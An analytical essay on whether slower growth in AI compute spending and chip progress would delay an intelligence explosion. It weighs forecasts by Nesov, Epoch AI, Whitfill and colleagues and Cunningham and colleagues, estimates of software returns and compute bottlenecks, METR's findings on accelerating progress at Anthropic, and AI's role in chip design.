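Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, examined what happens when funding for larger AI training systems runs out. He compared the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The later system would be about 160 times as fast, which means that speed grows 3.55-fold a year. From its cost of $22 billion to $28 billion, he estimated that spending on the largest system was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

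If spending levels off after 2028, training systems would get faster only at the pace of chip improvement, which Nesov took to be 1.4 times a year. They would have become 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years, until 2050. In the discussion under the post, he moved that date to 2045 because the richest companies would probably have larger budgets by then than in 2028.

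The dates assume that chips keep improving after funding stops growing. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* questioned this, arguing that keeping up the pace of chip improvement has taken ever more research, which chip companies pay for out of sales. If sales stop growing, research budgets will stop growing too, and progress might fall to almost nothing. Nesov replied that the effects of this decade's investment take many years to arrive and had not yet reached the industry. He accepted that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance also stalled.

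That exchange matters more to the Singularity argument than whether the date is 2045 or 2050, because it explains how the rate of progress could fall. If chip progress lost a tenth of its pace each year after 2028, the computing power available at constant spending would grow only another 29-fold, and the second 2,000-fold gain would never come. But as the same reader admitted, demand for phones and other electronics also pays for chip research, so research could keep growing even if AI spending levelled off.

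The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, more than the 1.1 × 10²¹ Nesov expected at Abilene. His figure for 2028 looks harder to reach. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to match 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, a quarter of what he projected for that year. Developers could still reach his figure by the end of 2028, or by spreading one training run over several sites.

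A different calculation starts from the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by speed, at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. If two companies with a combined 20% share grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's computing power kept tripling, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

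The industry's total computing power is growing more slowly than the computing power used in individual training runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the baseline growth of the world's supply at 1.35 times a year from better chips and 1.65 times from making more of them, or 2.2 times in total. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If a training run grows 5-fold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles each year, which can't continue for long.

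Keeping up growth of 4 times a year after that point would take extraordinary sums. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow 2.7-fold:

| Year | Spending needed if chips keep improving | If chips stop improving |
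|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $64 trillion |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | $256 trillion |

The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. Budgets would therefore have to stop growing at this pace around 2030 with or without chip progress, which delays that point by little more than a year. Epoch AI concludes in its article that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since flat spending still adds chips every year and the chips still improve.

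Longer project times may slow spending on computing before developers run out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the product. Investors want to see returns before they commit ten times as much, so a longer wait delays the next round of investment. OpenAI's computing stock was then growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

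In a simplified version, the first tenfold increase takes 2.9 years, the next 3.9 and the third 4.9, so a 1,000-fold gain takes 11.8 years instead of the 8.8 it would take at a constant rate. The growth rate keeps falling forever, but the total has no ceiling, so lead times alone would delay the Singularity rather than prevent it.

Spending could also stop much earlier for lack of customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and the next generation's at $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue falls short, companies may cut their investment sharply, which would slow the fivefold growth. As of late 2026 they had not done so. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the lead-time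 estimate.

### What a compute slowdown would do to AI progress

A delay in computing power need not delay AI capabilities by the same amount. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate the relationship using METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

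Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If E is the compute used for experiments and A is algorithmic efficiency, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore helps twice, once directly and once through better algorithms. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total,

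growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the effect of training compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. Ten times as much compute would then lengthen the time horizon 7.7-fold, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them should come from training compute. If the theory holds, the points for each family should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the lines should have the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the family and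 the test. Adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data raised this to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because the line flattened a little for the largest models and they tested only two families.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported in the press. In that forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

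Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Treating the slight flattening as real had a much larger effect, delaying week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The forecast could only have predicted a delay, because it assumes that compute keeps growing after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate and that computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. If compute had a ceiling, the same equation would also cap the time horizon. For example, if total compute could grow only 29-fold, the time horizon could grow only about 20-fold.

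The weakest part is the step from correlation to cause. Any two quantities that grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025 had growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one drove the other. The causal claim comes from the model's assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit the pace of new algorithms. That assumption also rules out a runaway driven by software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. If METR is right that extra training compute can't explain the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models, the proportional rule may already be failing.

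*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) leaves that possibility open. Its model also starts from METR's time horizons and allows for slower growth in chips, investment and energy, but it includes AI systems taking over parts of AI research and speeding it up. In some simulations, AI systems go from fully automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence comes only after more computing power becomes available. The forecasters say that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses. One forecaster, after adjusting the results by judgment, gave a median of mid-2032 for AI that can do all of a developer's coding, with a 10% chance that it comes after 2085.

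### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. Graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars had reached that speed by then, though ordinary processors had not. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by around 2020.

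That didn't happen. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second (speed times bits per number). For $1,000, that is 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, or 57 times too few. Gaming cards offer more speed for the money, but nothing like 57 times more. At 49% a year, the gap closes in about 2036, roughly 16 years late. (Allowing for inflation since 2005 takes about a year off.)

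Kurzweil's forecast missed because he expected growth to accelerate. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ in eleven years would have required growth by a factor of 2.3 every year, well above any rate that AI chips have sustained.

Three-dimensional molecular computing is also behind his schedule. In 1999 he expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of circuitry by 2019, and he relied on this successor to silicon to keep computing per dollar growing. Commercial processors still use silicon transistors. Manufacturers have started to build upwards, with stacked memory beside AI chips and IBM's stacked transistors, so he was partly right about the third dimension but wrong about the material and the date.

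Despite these misses, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, could still prove right. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that the forecasts Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI researcher Shane Legg based on the brain's computing power hold up well beside those of their contemporaries. This is generous to Moravec, whose first date was 2010, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2029. But Kurzweil's hardware error affected his AI forecast less than it might have, because developers made up for the shortfall in chip progress by spending far more than $1,000 on hardware. Colossus 2 performs about 150,000 times the 10¹⁶ operations a second that he thought a brain needed.

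People who expected AI to stall made the opposite mistake about money. In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told *Wired* that the field would soon hit a wall. He said the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures, and that nobody could afford nine or ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training runs that cost $500 million, already nine figures, and the next generation will cost ten figures. Pesenti was right that costs couldn't keep rising tenfold a year, but he put the limit far too low.

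In 2022, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made a more careful forecast. OpenAI had found in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. CSET argued that this could not last, because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models created bottlenecks between processors. It added that the slowdown might already have begun. Growth since 2020 has been fivefold a year, so CSET was right that the earlier rate would not last. At the slower rate, a 1,000-fold gain takes 4.3 years instead of 2.8.

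*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, based its forecast on electricity. Using ten times as many chips as GPT-5 would require a data centre of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, and the post noted that none existed and that building one would take years. By November 2026 the largest AI data centres were approaching a gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimated the building time at about two years. It is harder to establish whether the scaling of training runs slowed in the meantime, because Epoch AI has had little data on the training of leading closed models since early 2025.

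## Testing whether software can improve without better chips

A slower Moore's Law matters less if AI can keep improving with existing chips. Better training methods, data and code get more out of the same hardware, and AI systems now do some of the research that produces them. If this feedback loop is strong enough, an intelligence explosion could happen without any new chips. But if AI research needs more and more computing power, a slowdown in chips will slow software progress too.

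### When the software comes last

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a forecast they trace to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. In this forecast, cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, human-level software will probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Critics mostly dispute the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to write human-level software.

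Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the same work, concedes much to the critics. Since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Faster hardware did help in chess, computer vision and text processing, though better software often helped more. Perhaps progress in AI depended on a few rare insights, which don't come much faster when more people look for them. Sandberg thought 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 working for ten.

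If software is the bottleneck, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers wait for the missing idea. When it arrives, they can immediately run many copies of the new AI, or run it very fast. This surplus of computing power, which Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang", would make the explosion sudden. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and at first the explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. A Singularity should therefore be gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

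A slowdown in chips makes that combination easier to defend. Suppose a project's budget buys enough hardware to run one human-level mind, but the software arrives 20 years later. If computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, the same budget then runs about 2,900 copies. At 31% a year, it runs about 220. If growth starts at 49% but each year brings a tenth fewer doublings than the year before, it runs only 33. The slowdown makes the explosion much weaker, even though it doesn't delay the software. If hardware is missing instead, slower chips both postpone the first human-level AI and slow the growth that follows.

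Shulman and Sandberg's case for a gentle early Singularity has weakened since 2010, because training an AI now takes far more computing than running it. A developer with barely enough chips to train a human-level AI will have enough to run a great many copies. At peak speed and with enough memory, Colossus 2 could run about 1.5 million minds if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. So a large overhang could exist even if the software came early.

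### The software feedback loop

Whether those copies could start an explosion on fixed hardware depends on how much research each improvement takes. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many. Let R be all the research effort spent so far. A simple model is

A = Rʳ,

where r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling R multiplies A by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

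Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up, and if r is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

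| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | 209,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

In the speed-doubling argument of 1996, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this formula, that requires r to be infinite, meaning that improvements never get harder to find.

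Even with r above 1, part of the cycle may be hard to speed up. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. Training runs and experiments set a minimum for that time. If every doubling takes at least three months, 40 doublings at r = 1.2 take almost 11 years instead of 4.5.

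### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, a shortcut that works while software improves at a steady pace. They assume software efficiency has tripled each year, meaning developers needed a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the computing power available for research also roughly tripled each year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which is the border between speeding up and slowing down.

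Other published growth rates give values of r on both sides of the border. If research effort tripled each year and software improved 2.5-fold, r is 0.83. It is 1.14 if software improved 3.5-fold, and 2.1 if it improved tenfold, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used 0.95 in their forecast of a compute slowdown. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the data, but they lead to very different outcomes in the table.

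The data are weak. Researchers usually can't observe software progress directly, so they infer it from the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain, and companies have published little about training compute since 2024. Staff counts include people who do no research. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between salaries, experiments and running AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, and if it is, the estimate of r will fall unless software progress speeds up too.

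According to the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more effort than the last, but the doublings still speed up because the number of researchers grows by 100%.

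### Experiments need chips

The formula for the feedback loop includes only the researchers' thinking, but AI researchers also need chips, because they learn which ideas work by training models. A million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. If it is right, the slowdown in chips would again be decisive.

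How serious a shortage of computing power is depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. The table shows what happens to research effort when the number of researchers grows but computing power does not, assuming that the two start out equally important.

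| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | No limit | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the researchers' share of the effort must exceed 1, so with equal shares r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, the loop dies out unless each improvement makes the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

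The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace people with computing, a fall in its relative price should raise computing per employee more than proportionally. Computing per employee did rise that much, and the estimate was 2.58.

That version ignores the growing size of AI models. An experiment that was informative for a small model may be much less useful for one a thousand times larger, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. They calculated this number by dividing a company's computing power for research by the computing power used to train its leading models. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable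 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more experiments.

So the same companies' data can support either side, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither estimate is very reliable, because there are only 27 observations and one important series is mostly assumed. A press report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change, but if the true ratio drifted over the decade,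 the estimate could be far off.

Defenders of a software explosion reply that better researchers can waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, and can test those ideas on small models. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the frontier size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. But this fixed advantage would speed up research only once. To keep the feedback loop going, AI systems would have to get steadily better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

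A more common reply is that more efficient software makes experiments need less computing power. This reply fails in the second version because the same efficiency makes the next frontier model correspondingly more advanced, so an experiment close to that frontier takes as large a share of the company's chips as before.

Research in 2026 has not produced a better estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers whether they would make more progress with twice the staff or twice the chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the related problem of tasks that only people can do. In its model, better software lets the same chips supply more AI research and also shrinks the share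 of tasks that still need a person. But the model explicitly leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection about chips.

### Software that needs bigger computers

Slower progress in chips could also hold back software if the best algorithms help only on large machines. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Gundlach and others found training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of 58-fold and 9,500-fold. Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore have depended on the growth of computing power.

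The usual calculation treats the two as interchangeable. If T is training compute, ability depends on A × T, and a tenfold gain in software is worth exactly as much as ten times the chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is ability and min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Software helps here only until A reaches T. If T stays at 100, C cannot rise above 10,000, however good the algorithms get. In such a world, an army of AI researchers might invent brilliant methods that nobody has the hardware to use.

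The finding could also be explained by what developers were looking for. They knew their computers would keep getting more powerful, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for ones that get the most out of a small machine. If hardware stopped improving, they would presumably start looking for the second kind. The historical data come entirely from a period of improving hardware, so they can't show how well that search would go.

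### The ceiling on fixed hardware

Software can't improve forever on the same chips, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation. Some parts of the software are already near their limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. If a job consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves only one of them, the total computing required can't fall by more than half. They expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also speed up the part it hadn't improved.

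Forethought estimated how far software can improve before it reaches its overall ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. It estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years. For AI, it used a projected GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation is equally useful to both, the AI needs 100,000 times as much computing to learn, which leaves room for software to improve by five orders of magnitude.

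Forethought then argued that even the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution had to fit the brain's algorithms to biological constraints. Forethought added four to ten orders of magnitude for these factors, bringing the total to nine to fifteen. The midpoint gives the published figure of about 12, or a trillionfold.

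Only the first part of this estimate rests on a calculation, and that calculation is uncertain. With Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the five orders of magnitude could be anywhere from three to seven. The result also depends on how much compute was used to train the AI. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have two orders of magnitude less room for improvement than Forethought's GPT-6. The four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain are a judgment about learners that nobody has built. A range of seven to seventeen orders of magnitude would be easier to defend than a midpoint of 12.

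Even seven orders of magnitude is far more than the 200-fold gain left in present transistors. Twelve would be 40 doublings, the last column of the earlier table. A ceiling at that level would stop a loop with r = 1.2 after 4.5 years but would hardly affect one with r = 0.7. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve about 500-fold in the first 20 years, more than twice the gain Ho and colleagues expect from the rest of the present chip technology. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway on fixed hardware, but not large gains from software.

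### What the developers' figures show

In these models, the loop begins when AI does all the research, but by late 2026 AI was doing only part of it. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that in August its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. InfoCom's article covers a paper in which Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies warn that years of progress could take months, though they accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could prevent this.

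If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the rest. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80% of the company's code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later.

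Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large such gains must be for AI progress to speed itself up without more staff or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises the score by roughly 6.5 points. With r = 1, the feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

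They compared this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is compound growth of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overrate such gains and staff time is only one input to research.

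The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs. A value above 1 means that the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Software triples each year (r = 1) | Software improves tenfold (r = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold (Kwa's minimum) | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.5-fold (change in METR's survey) | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Only the most generous pair of assumptions passes the threshold. All these values are averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have added more than the first. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming.

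Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His range corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold gain in research effort in the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, with r = 1. METR's survey result falls inside that range, so the disagreement is largely about how much to trust what AI company employees say about their own productivity.

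According to Noahpinion, Naam's other reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, that progress will need exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years by working on easy problems with enormous persistence. But a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, so the comparison is weakest where chips matter.

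Naam's claim that progress had not sped up now looks doubtful. In November, METR estimated from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data that the company's models had been improving faster since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make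 that much harder.

If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency used to triple each year (these are industry-wide figures, not Anthropic's). For overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast, software has to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to such easily checked tasks than to be general. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI had already found faster progress on three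 of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and attributed it to reasoning models, so an acceleration doesn't have to come from automated research.

A faster pace also does not prove that the self-improvement loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Its report is good evidence that software progress can speed up when the growth of computing power does not. But Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period, so the company has not yet had to improve its software on a fixed stock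 of chips.

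## Estimating what AI could add through chip design, factories and power

Physics limits how much computing a kilogram of matter can do, but people can still build more computers. The slowdown in Moore's Law also reflects what human researchers achieved, and automated researchers might do better. AI could therefore add computing power by improving chips faster or by building more of them.

### What each doubling cost in research

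Transistor density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, where they measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of density by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and toolmakers by the wage of a skilled worker.

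An 18-fold rise over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. The table shows what a tenfold increase in research effort would achieve if that trend held and the next doubling took today's researchers two years.

| Research effort | Next doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 years | 39 years |
| Grows 7% a year, as before | 2 years | 20 years |
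| Rises tenfold at once, then stays constant | 2.4 months | 3.9 years |

After about 17 doublings, the work would be ten times as hard and the pace would return to one doubling every two years. The last row also assumes that ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done. If they get only about 3.2 (√10) times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same equipment, ten doublings take 12.5 years.

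Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, objects to treating steady exponential growth as normal. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it's no surprise that the later step takes more people. That is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but the Singularity argument is about proportional growth. If density doubles at no extra cost, the same money runs twice as many AI researchers, whatever the starting point.

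By that standard, the historical record is surprisingly favorable to defenders of the Singularity argument. Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling of cumulative research effort produced about five doublings of transistor density. This ratio, r, only has to exceed 1 for a feedback loop to speed up. If AI did all the research and benefited immediately from every gain in density, each doubling of density would take 43% less time than the last. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would fit into 4.7 years.

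The record since 2014 is much worse. At TSMC's recent pace, density takes more than nine years to double. If yearly research effort had stayed constant, a doubling would now take about 4.5 times as much research as in the early 2010s. Density doubled roughly twice in between, so each doubling would have taken more than twice as much research as the one before, which puts r at about 0.9. Research budgets have grown, so the true value is probably lower.

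Suppose the next doubling of transistor density would take nine years at today's level of effort, and effort then rises tenfold. Ten doublings would take 18 years if each is 14% harder than the last, but about 920 years if each is twice as hard. Two density measurements are too few to establish that each doubling is twice as hard, and stacking transistors could make the next doublings easier. Still, using the 18-fold figure to predict what automated researchers could do means extrapolating from a period in which shrinking flat transistors still worked well.

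### What AI does in chip design

To design a chip, engineers decide on its architecture, write code that describes the circuits, check that the code does what they intended, and lay out the transistors and wires. AI entered this process at the layout stage. Nvidia must redesign 2,500 to 3,000 small standard blocks, such as logic gates, for each new manufacturing process, and according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a system called NVCell now does that work. One of NVCell's programs proposes layouts and another corrects violations of the manufacturing rules. Google's AlphaChip cut floorplanning, the placing of a chip's large blocks, from months to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has a stake in Ricursive, which AlphaChip's creators founded.

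AI systems in 2026 can also write circuit code, run simulation software, read the results and try again. Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design* reports the claim that agents from Cadence, which makes chip design software, will speed up one part of checking chip designs at Nvidia more than 40-fold. Downing's (2026) *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that Cadence's rival Synopsys has introduced seven specialised agents, due for general release by the end of the year.

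None of these gains has been independently confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* found that every published speed-up was reported by the vendors or their customers, often against different baselines. Conventional software still checks each change an agent proposes, and Synopsys says that engineers "must always be in the loop". Cadence calls its product fully autonomous, but one of its managers described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain", where Level 5 is the top of the company's own scale.

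Research papers describe more modest results. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), agents designed two simple processors, using about a million tokens for each, and engineers helped when the agents got stuck on errors. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), Ding, Sun and colleagues compared agents that write low-level circuit code directly with agents that start from a more abstract description and refine the result. Over 11 tasks, the second group's circuits ran 2.6 times as fast on average. So the agents still gain a lot from design knowledge that people built into the tools.

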